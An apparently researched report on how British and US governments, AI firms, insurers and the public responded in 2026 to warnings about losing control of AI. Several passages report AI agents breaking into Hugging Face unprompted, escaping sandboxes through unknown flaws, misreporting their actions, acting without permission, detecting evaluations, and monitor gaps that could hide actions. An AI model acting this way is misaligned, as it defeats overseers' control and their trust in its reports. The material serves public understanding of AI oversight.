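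Both statements reached Parliament within hours, but the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said little in reply. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, the opposition politician Ed Davey asked him about a newspaper report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and added that it could also provide solutions. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, went further and called for a treaty on superintelligence.

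In the United States, President Trump responded to the alarm with "It's going to be fine". He also wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, the Associated Press reported in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. On 28 September, a group of AI pioneers and executives warned that the chance to act might disappear if AI began to improve itself, according to Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

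The White House accord followed the next day, 21 days after Coxon's resignation. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026), a Hungarian news report, lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. They promised voluntary safety measures without saying how they would carry them out. AFP's account, in The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*, mentions internal controls and outside analysts. It describes the promises as an alternative to government rules; Trump still called the danger a "hoax".

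The accord gained deadlines in December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

### Timing in the AI Security Institute's letter

Burnham changed his tone on 30 November, when he told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He relied on a four-page letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had addressed to him the day before, which his office published that afternoon. The institute used its own tests and data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers.

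Accounts of the letter by Reuters, the Associated Press and ai-monitor give no date for a catastrophe. The reported remarks on timing are these:

- The prospect of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months". Reuters quotes this in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.
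- "On the current course", AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute believed this but remained "highly uncertain".
- Signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only after it has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which summarises a report by Politico.
- The use of AI to develop AI could substantially speed up progress as early as 2027. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports this, and adds that the institute did not know for certain when development would accelerate or by how much.

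The 2027 date therefore comes from a single second-hand account in Russian. Reuters and the Associated Press mention 2027 only as the year of Britain's summit. If the account is right, 2027 is the year given for a possible speed-up in research, not for harm. On the same day, the AI Security Institute published its *Technical primer* for general readers, which gives no year in its opening summary. The primer describes the extent and speed of the change as uncertain and gives reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

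The letter's warning was conditional on AI taking over the work of AI research, and the institute could show how far this had gone. In February 2026, Claude models did most of the work in less than 1% of Anthropic's research tasks. By August they did so in 26%, under human supervision. For each day of their own work, the average OpenAI researcher was directing nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents, up from half a day at the start of the year. Neither figure amounts to recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic had not yet recorded a fully autonomous process for developing a model.

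The institute paired these numbers with evidence that human checking was falling behind. An automated monitor at Anthropic had flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work, and people looked at about 50 of them. In the institute's own tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised in 85% of runs that it was being tested, although the testers had tried to disguise this.

Inc. Russia notes that much of the evidence came from the developers' own estimates. The institute also listed reasons progress could slow, including shortages of computing power and new training data. A sceptic could accept every figure and still doubt the forecast, because a share of research tasks does not measure how much faster the research as a whole is going.

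### The attack on a ministry and the British response

In the week before Burnham spoke, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take some services offline. Nobody had yet established who was responsible. Burnham told the committee that AI tools had enabled the attack. His office, 10 Downing Street, was more cautious in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which said that investigations were continuing and that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it.

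Some of the measures Burnham announced dealt with the loss of human control that the institute had described. He created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency. He wanted it to include four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He also asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI, which was drafting voluntary standards.

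The other kind dealt with cyberattacks and was more concrete. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and a rapid review of every department's defences, and promised a National Cyber Action Plan for 9 December. The government would also pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and brings data centres under the rules. Ministers had introduced that bill in November 2025, a year before the attack. Afterwards they added an amendment committing them to review whether the new rules should cover government services, such as the ministry that had been attacked.

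The attack on the ministry and the Hugging Face break-in involved different hazards. AI agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to attack it, whereas an unknown attacker seems to have used AI as a tool against the ministry. Better cyber defences help against both, but a law about reporting attacks on hospitals and power stations does little to control an AI system inside a laboratory. Burnham presented the two together, which gave the less familiar danger of AI agents attacking without being told to some of the urgency of the attack that had just interrupted public services.

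### What moved Burnham between September and November

When Burnham gave his mild answer on 9 September, the Hugging Face break-in was already public. Coxon had given a date and Hubinger a probability, and both men worked or had worked at a leading company. Burnham was paying some attention to AI, and had already given Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. Still, The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times' view that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" for him when he took office in July. The November announcements probably required something that was missing in September.

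A recent UK case counts against missing dates and probabilities as the main reason governments fail to act on AI warnings. In December 2025 Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that humanity might have to choose by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports his warning alongside the parliamentary campaign for binding rules. The responsible ministry replied that AI was already regulated, and neither the warning nor the campaign produced a bill.

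But more alarming forecasts arrived in November. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. By simple extrapolation from this report, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, predicted a potential takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause, according to Mowshowitz (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026). AISI used METR's estimate of the pace in its letter. None of the accounts of the letter mentions Christiano's forecast, so officials may have passed on the estimate without his timeline.

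Insiders' statements had their clearest effect in September. They led to the exchange in Parliament and to Jones's call for a treaty, and they may have hastened the White House accord, which came three weeks after Coxon resigned. But the accord contained voluntary company controls, not what 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had requested in July, when they asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI research (letter reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Insiders' alarm had more influence than their specific requests, at least in the short run.

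Visible incidents explain more of the British change. Burnham acted about a week after the attack on the ministry, but four months after the Hugging Face break-in. The writer Tom Ough, whom The Week also quotes, credits both the attack and the institute's letter with getting Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. The difference in speed fits Birkland's account, since the ministry serves millions of people and British voters could see the disruption. His account would also explain why the cyber measures were more detailed.

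Even after the break-ins, experts disagreed about what they meant. In October, 463 experts, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement asking developers to keep models with strong hacking abilities off the internet by default and proposing an international body to record containment failures. They warned that without changes such incidents would continue and do far more damage. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to Infostart, he thought the incidents pointed mainly to engineering errors rather than a threat to human existence.

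Demonstrations of what AI could do led officials to act before anything went wrong. In spring 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found an "unprecedented" ability to carry out cyberattacks, though the testers had given it explicit instructions and access. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that two ministers, Liz Kendall and Dan Jarvis, then wrote to businesses across Britain, asking boards to make cyber security a priority. In the United States, banks warned the Treasury that spring about the danger to payment systems, and Trump's order of June 2026, which included a voluntary scheme for testing new models, came soon afterwards. Officials in both countries had a specific ability and a specific target to consider, and they took or asked for precautions, all of them voluntary, without a date or an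 accident.

The institute also measures how fast AI is improving. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 was doubling in under five. At the first rate, the length almost triples in a year, and at the second it grows more than fivefold. A minister can use this trend to estimate roughly how far AI would advance during a two-year legislative process, even though it doesn't give a date for a catastrophe.

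Of the four explanations, the attack and the evidence of capability fit the timing in Britain best, because both were new or much stronger in late November. The available evidence does not show which of the two mattered more. It also does not establish that the letter caused the announcements, since Burnham had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date, and he chose to publish it alongside his own plans. He may have needed the letter partly to justify a decision he was already close to making. The G20 presidency also gave him a reason to choose a subject for the coming year, regardless of what had happened to the ministry.

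### The same warnings in London and Washington

British and American leaders heard the same warnings within days of each other. Burnham accepted that AI might escape human control and proposed an international agreement. Trump dismissed the danger, but his administration was the first to obtain promises from the companies. Its agencies were also the first to publish detailed guidance on the kind of incident that occurred in July.

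That guidance appeared on 16 October. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten practices from three US agencies for organisations that train or test AI agents. The agencies defined both a near miss and a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and compromises its operator's limits or oversight. The practices include assessing risks before a test and building ways to stop agents quickly. They closely follow the pattern of the summer's incidents, but they are voluntary.

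| Measure after July 2026 | Who is meant to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 29 September | Six US companies | Voluntary; safety teams and auditors due by 31 December |
| US incident practices, 16 October | Organisations that train or test AI agents | Voluntary guidance |
| British Cabinet committee on AI, 30 November | Ministers | Announced |
| Manchester Compact | G20 governments | Announced; agreement sought by November 2027 |
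| AISI standards | AI companies | Announced; voluntary once published |
| Cyber reviews, 30 November | British government departments | Ordered |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres and IT providers | Binding once in force, but introduced before July 2026 |

The two countries' budgets match their leaders' statements better than these measures do. Britain's AISI has roughly eight times the budget of its US counterpart, according to the Associated Press. Britain's Budget set aside a further £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defence, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

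Britain has less power over the companies that build the models, most of which are American. Its institute depends on their cooperation, as the report about the withheld Anthropic model suggested. In October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as keeping a delicate balance between staying in touch with the leading developers' progress and growing calls for regulation. The compact is similarly weak because it depends on other countries. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, 2026) argues that Britain can lead on international guardrails but needs the United States and China to join, and Trump has rejected such guardrails. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the November 2027 summit. That is the firmest date in his plan for keeping AI under human control, and it comes from the diplomatic calendar rather than an estimate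 of when the danger will arrive.

### The claim that only accidents produce action

Governments sometimes act on a warning before the harm it describes has occurred. Before the Bletchley summit in 2023, the British government published a discussion paper on the risks of advanced AI that drew on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the plans for AISI a few days later, the harms it could cite were real but much smaller than a loss of control, such as chatbots that had encouraged harmful actions. It attributed the fear of losing control to "some experts". Britain still built the institute, which made a better warning possible three years later, when it supplied the letter on which Burnham relied.

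Binding measures also came before the summer of 2026. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 were both in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. When the 463 experts published their letter, the EU commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, replied that the Act was suited to dealing with the risks from uncontrolled AI systems. Narayan, by contrast, faced the question of whether Britain needed such a law.

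A more careful claim is that governments will not accept expensive or unpopular measures until an accident has happened. The record up to 2025 gives this some support, because Newsom vetoed the stricter California bill and Britain delayed its promised one. But the incidents of 2026 have not led to such measures. In September, Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, and the measures Burnham announced twelve weeks later included no new legal duty on AI developers.

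Five months is a short time to judge by. The US oil law took 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill, even though proposals were already before Congress, and the EU and California each took more than a year after the extinction statement to bring in their laws. If Britain and the United States still rely on voluntary promises at the end of 2027, it will be much harder to argue that they were only waiting for an accident.

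## How have companies responded?

The companies that build the most advanced AI kept building it after their leaders signed the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused part of its work for two weeks or less, after its AI systems reached the internet without permission. The heads of rival companies have since publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, but they want to do it together. Outside the industry, some insurers have moved to exclude AI losses from their policies, and bond prices give little sign that investors expect AI to transform or end the economy.

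### Why a company that believes the warning may keep building

Companies explain their conduct mainly by competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard name for the problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. An example with invented numbers shows when this holds. Two companies each choose between racing and slowing down:

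| | Company's profit | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 50 | 10% |
| Company races, rival slows down | 80 | 8% |
| Company slows down, rival races | 20 | 8% |
| Both slow down | 50 | 2% |

The danger falls only a little if only one company slows down, because the other may still build the dangerous system. Let *C* be the company's loss in a catastrophe, in the same units as profit. Each choice is worth its profit minus the chance of catastrophe times *C*. If the rival races, slowing down is worth 20 − 0.08*C* and racing is worth 50 − 0.10*C*, so slowing down is better only when *C* is above 1,500. If the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 50 − 0.02*C* and racing is worth 80 − 0.08*C*, so slowing down is better when *C* is above 500.

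A company with *C* below 500 therefore races whatever its rival does, which is the prisoner's dilemma. If *C* is between 500 and 1,500, the company wants to slow down only if it is confident that its rival will too, so it mainly needs a way to check on the rival. If *C* is above 1,500, the company should slow down even if its rival doesn't.

This is awkward for anyone who signed a statement about extinction, since no loss is larger. The usual defence is that one company slowing down alone would not reduce the danger at all. If the chance of catastrophe stays at 10% when a careful company drops back, the sacrifice is not worthwhile at any value of *C*, and the chance may even rise if a careless rival takes the lead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), arguing that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices,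 partly because they compete for the same recruits. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Whether a company should slow down alone thus depends heavily on how much its restraint would lower the danger for everyone, which nobody has measured.

A missing date makes it easier for companies to wait for their rivals to agree to slow down. Slowing down costs money at once, while the harm it might prevent could be years away. If a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years, roughly Evan Hubinger's figure, is spread evenly over that period, the chance in any one month is about 0.09%, or one in 1,100. A company that waits another month runs a small extra risk, and next month it can make the same calculation. After 120 months it has run the full 10%. If everyone knew the date, there would be a last month in which companies could safely wait.

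### The employees' statement of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by AI company employees, asked the US government to help change these incentives. It was published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the employees wanted the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for a slowdown at the time. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against any company slowing down alone.

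The signatories gave no date. In the text Mowshowitz reproduces, they wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research and that it was hard to predict exactly how much this would speed up progress.

The employees' statement was less rebellious than it sounds. The programmer Simon Willison, who gives a later count of 1,324 signatories, lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI could support the text without slowing down, but some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people had to coordinate to slow the race if they were to survive.

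### Amodei's essay and its time claims

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up AI research since roughly the summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable.

Anthropic had taken a different position less than a month earlier. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The break-in was already public by then. Between that remark and the essay, the evaluator METR published its investigation of the incident, which Amodei cites. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic only four days before the essay, though Amodei did not list the resignation among his reasons.

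Amodei worried in the essay that in "6–12 months" a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The warning gives a period, roughly March to September 2027, but no probability. The period applies to the swarm's abilities, and the damage would happen only if the agents were also about as badly misaligned as those of July.

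Amodei also wanted development to slow before models reached critical abilities. He thought "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well, but he did not say when models would reach that point.

Amodei used the same idea to explain why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from them about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable answer for laboratory research. It is weaker for the laws, inspectors and international agreements he now wants quickly, because these take years to set up and can be developed without a dangerous model to study.

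His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so the evaluators could check whether a company follows its own safety practices. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. In the example above, evaluators would help companies that would slow down if they could trust each other, but evaluators alone do not slow anyone down.

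Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported the proposal. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators. Governments were less willing. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then began planning a joint standards body with no government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

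In November Amodei proposed a law that would include audits, outside evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI slowed down briefly without waiting for its rivals. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models meant for release. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to finish, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability in its own safety framework. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and gave no date for starting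 it.

OpenAI had mainly monitored the work it considered most dangerous, but it began requiring monitoring whenever its stronger models used tools during this kind of training or during tests. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers.

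The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that an agent had used this gap to query a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of agents to break out of their closed test environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that some of them reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training with no connection to the internet.

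Outsiders could confirm only part of this. In a pilot review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired the affected systems, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

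Shortly after announcing the September pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and had continued tasks without asking permission. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), each model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to staff use and another before release.

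Specific events set off both pauses. General warnings had circulated for years without stopping a training run at OpenAI, but the company acted within weeks of the July break-in and almost immediately in September. Its August announcement does not mention the employees' statement or any other public warning. General warnings may still have mattered earlier, when OpenAI decided which abilities would count as critical before any of its models had them. Altman cited that kind of advance commitment when he explained the pause, saying the company had "always said" it would act if abilities outran safety (The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*).

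Warnings played a larger part in the talk of a joint slowdown. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting in early September, after resignations and former researchers' warnings had spread widely online. He also reports that OpenAI had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription because it was so short of computing power. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to ration its computers as well as a safety reason. By then it had also launched GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks after announcing the August pause, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a lasting disadvantage.

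### The lawsuit over a joint slowdown

Companies that will slow down only together need an agreement, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one.

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They hope to represent paying users across the country. Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the leaders formed a pact, largely through their public statements of 12 September, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the employees' statement as a sign that coordination began earlier.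 According to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, they do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

Two weeks before the suit, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had called on the leading companies to work together to eliminate the risk of catastrophe. A company could reasonably conclude that it would be criticized if it refused to coordinate and sued if it agreed.

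Current and former antitrust officials doubt that the companies need an exemption from antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way to keep competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

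In these assurances, officials point to a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks, but that policy does not settle the harder question of whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them. The antitrust suit was still under way in November, when a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The court may have to decide whether several public statements of support amount to an agreement.

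### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think AI companies warn about their products to sell them, because buyers will assume that a machine that might take over the internet is impressive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion.

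Others suspect Anthropic of trying to shape the rules. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect Anthropic from newcomers, who could not afford to comply. The article also questions the independence of the evaluators Amodei favours. One of them, METR, gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.

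The charge that AI risk warnings are advertising fits badly with what some companies have done. OpenAI delayed its research, accepted a large monitoring bill and told the public that a new model had misled users about its actions, which seems an unlikely way to attract customers. Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed. O'Callahan (2026), who signed the July statement, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he believes every signatory he knows is sincere. He suspects that people look for hidden motives partly because sincere warnings would be disturbing. Researchers with no AI model to sell, such as Yoshua Bengio, give similar warnings. But visible restraint may also win trust, and Altman described the cancelled release as part of the normal course of business.

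Someone using a warning as advertising would also do better to leave out the date. Amodei put a time limit on his worry about a swarm of agents, so by September 2027 his critics will be able to ask how close AI came to what he described.

Honest people can favour rules that suit their employer, so sincerity is a poor answer to the charge that AI companies seek rules that benefit them. The design of the rules matters more. California's SB 53 exempts smaller developers from most of its requirements, so a legislature can regulate the leading companies without overburdening their small competitors. Anthropic also denies ever asking for a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, although they may be its most serious long-term competition. Even so, a company that helps write the limits on its own industry has an obvious interest in where they are set, and Karpf's objection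 to letting Amodei set the pace applies even if Amodei is sincere.

### Banks, insurers and annual reports

Firms that use AI without building it can't slow the technology down, so they mostly try to limit their own losses. Banks were already spending heavily on security before the recent warnings. In his 2019 letter to shareholders, Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase put the bank's spending on cybersecurity at nearly $600 million a year. Criminals attack banks constantly, so a bank can set its budget from its own record of attacks. It can budget for AI models that find software flaws in the same way, because they make a familiar attack faster and more common. No bank has a record of losses from a general loss of human control over AI, so banks can't budget for that risk this way.

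Insurers set prices by estimating how often a loss will occur and how much it will cost, and they may refuse to cover a loss when they can't estimate either. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One fear is that a fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time.

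An insurer can exclude AI-related harm from a policy without knowing when the harm will come. The exclusion moves the loss to the customer without making it smaller or less likely, so it is not itself a precaution. It could still lead customers to be more careful with AI, because they would have to pay for their own accidents.

The Conference Board, an American business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material AI risk in their annual reports in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The most common concern was damage to reputation. A company can add such a disclosure without giving a date or probability or changing anything else, and it helps protect the company from shareholders who might later complain that nobody warned them.

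### What interest rates suggest about investors' expectations

In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates (rates after inflation) to test whether investors expect *transformative AI*. They defined this as AI that causes either explosive economic growth or human extinction. People who expect to be either far richer or dead in twenty years have less reason to save today, so they save less and try to borrow more, which pushes up real interest rates.

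In a simplified version, the real interest rate is

*r* = *ρ* + *θg* + *δ*

where *ρ* measures impatience, *g* is the expected yearly growth of consumption, *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. If *ρ* is 1%, *θ* is 1, growth is 2% and nobody expects extinction, the rate is 3%. Growth of 30% a year would raise it to 31%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found long-term real rates far too low in early 2023 for markets to be expecting either kind of transformation with high probability in the following 30 years.

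Investors could be wrong. The three economists replied that anyone who knows better can profit by betting that interest rates will rise. That is harder for someone who expects extinction, because the bet pays off only if other investors become alarmed before it happens, and few people can borrow large sums to spend in the meantime. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may also save more, which pushes rates down. Government debt and borrowing to build data centres push rates up, so a rise would not prove that investors had come to believe the warnings.

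Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to avoid some of these problems in 2025 by looking at bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average, whereas the test predicts a rise if each release made transformative AI seem more likely. In their model, the fall means investors expected slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely.

The test is also much better at detecting a boom than a moderate risk of disaster. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is about 1.05% a year, which would raise the rate in the example from 3% to just over 4%. Real rates can move that far for ordinary reasons, so investors could take Hubinger's warning seriously without a visible effect on the bond market.

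## Why do people who accept the warning take few precautions?

Most Americans say they worry that AI could threaten human survival, but few put it among the issues that matter most to them. Research on floods, earthquakes and fires suggests that people take precautions when they know of a step they believe will work. Almost nobody has offered individuals such a step against losing control of AI, and without a date people can easily put off acting. Many want governments to act instead, which is reasonable for someone with little influence over AI.

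### What the polls measure

In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults whether several predictions about AI were likely to come true "at some point in the future". 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. The question set no time limit, so someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 500 years could give the same answer as someone who expects it in five.

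The answers are also hard to reconcile. In the same list, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, while 63% thought the loss of control likely, so at least 24% must have called both likely. The published results show no "not sure" answers to this question, so some people without a settled view probably picked "somewhat likely". Only 20% called the destruction of humanity very likely.

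Poll results vary widely with the wording of the question. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of respondents were concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. In early summer, 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled for the American magazine The Argument thought extinction from AI was likely (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

Americans heard much more about human extinction from AI in September, after warnings from Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll from the following week in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human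 survival. SmarterArticles' commentary *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) concludes that belief in the danger "rose on cue". It may have, but the pollsters asked different questions, and someone who sees a moderate risk of extinction might still think it unlikely.

Support for restrictions is also broad. A poll by AP-NORC, a research centre linked to the Associated Press, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the spring, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

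AI does much worse when surveys compare it with other issues. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44% of voters called AI very important to their vote, placing it 11th of 16 issues, while 84% said the same of the economy. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that in a second AP-NORC survey in October, 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote and 85% named the economy. In The Argument's poll, only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Part of the difference comes from the format, because Pew's voters could call every issue very important while The Argument's had to choose.

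The Argument asked the same voters about extinction and about their top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. About 2% thought extinction likely and did rank AI that highly, which is roughly one in fourteen of those who thought it likely. Among everyone else, the proportion was about one in eighteen. Rounding makes these figures approximate, but expecting extinction seems to have had little effect on whether a voter treated AI as a leading issue.

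### Lindell and Perry's model of protective action

The disaster researchers Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry developed the *Protective Action Decision Model* to explain how people respond to hazards such as hurricanes, floods and earthquakes. In their 2012 version, people start with signs of the hazard, the behaviour of others, and warnings. They have to receive, pay attention to and understand this information before it shapes what they think of the threat, the available precautions, and the officials and experts involved.

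The person then works through a series of questions. The table lists them alongside what a typical AI extinction warning offers a member of the public.

| Stage | The person's question | Answer in an undated AI extinction warning |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Is there a real threat that I should pay attention to? | Yes, according to many experts |
| Risk assessment | Do I need to protect myself? | The harm would be total, but its chance and timing are unknown |
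| Search for a precaution | What could I do? | Usually nothing for individuals |
| Choice of a precaution | Which option is best? | No options to compare |
| Implementation | Do I need to do it now? | No answer |

An unclear answer at any stage can send people back to look for more information. The missing date causes trouble at the second stage, because people consider how soon a harm could reach them when they judge whether they need protection. It causes more trouble at the last stage, because people can't work out how long they can safely wait. If a hurricane will arrive in 24 hours, and a family needs 6 hours to secure the house and 10 to drive inland, the family can wait at most 8 hours before starting. A family warned about AI can't calculate such a deadline, so on any given day it can reasonably put off preparing until the next.

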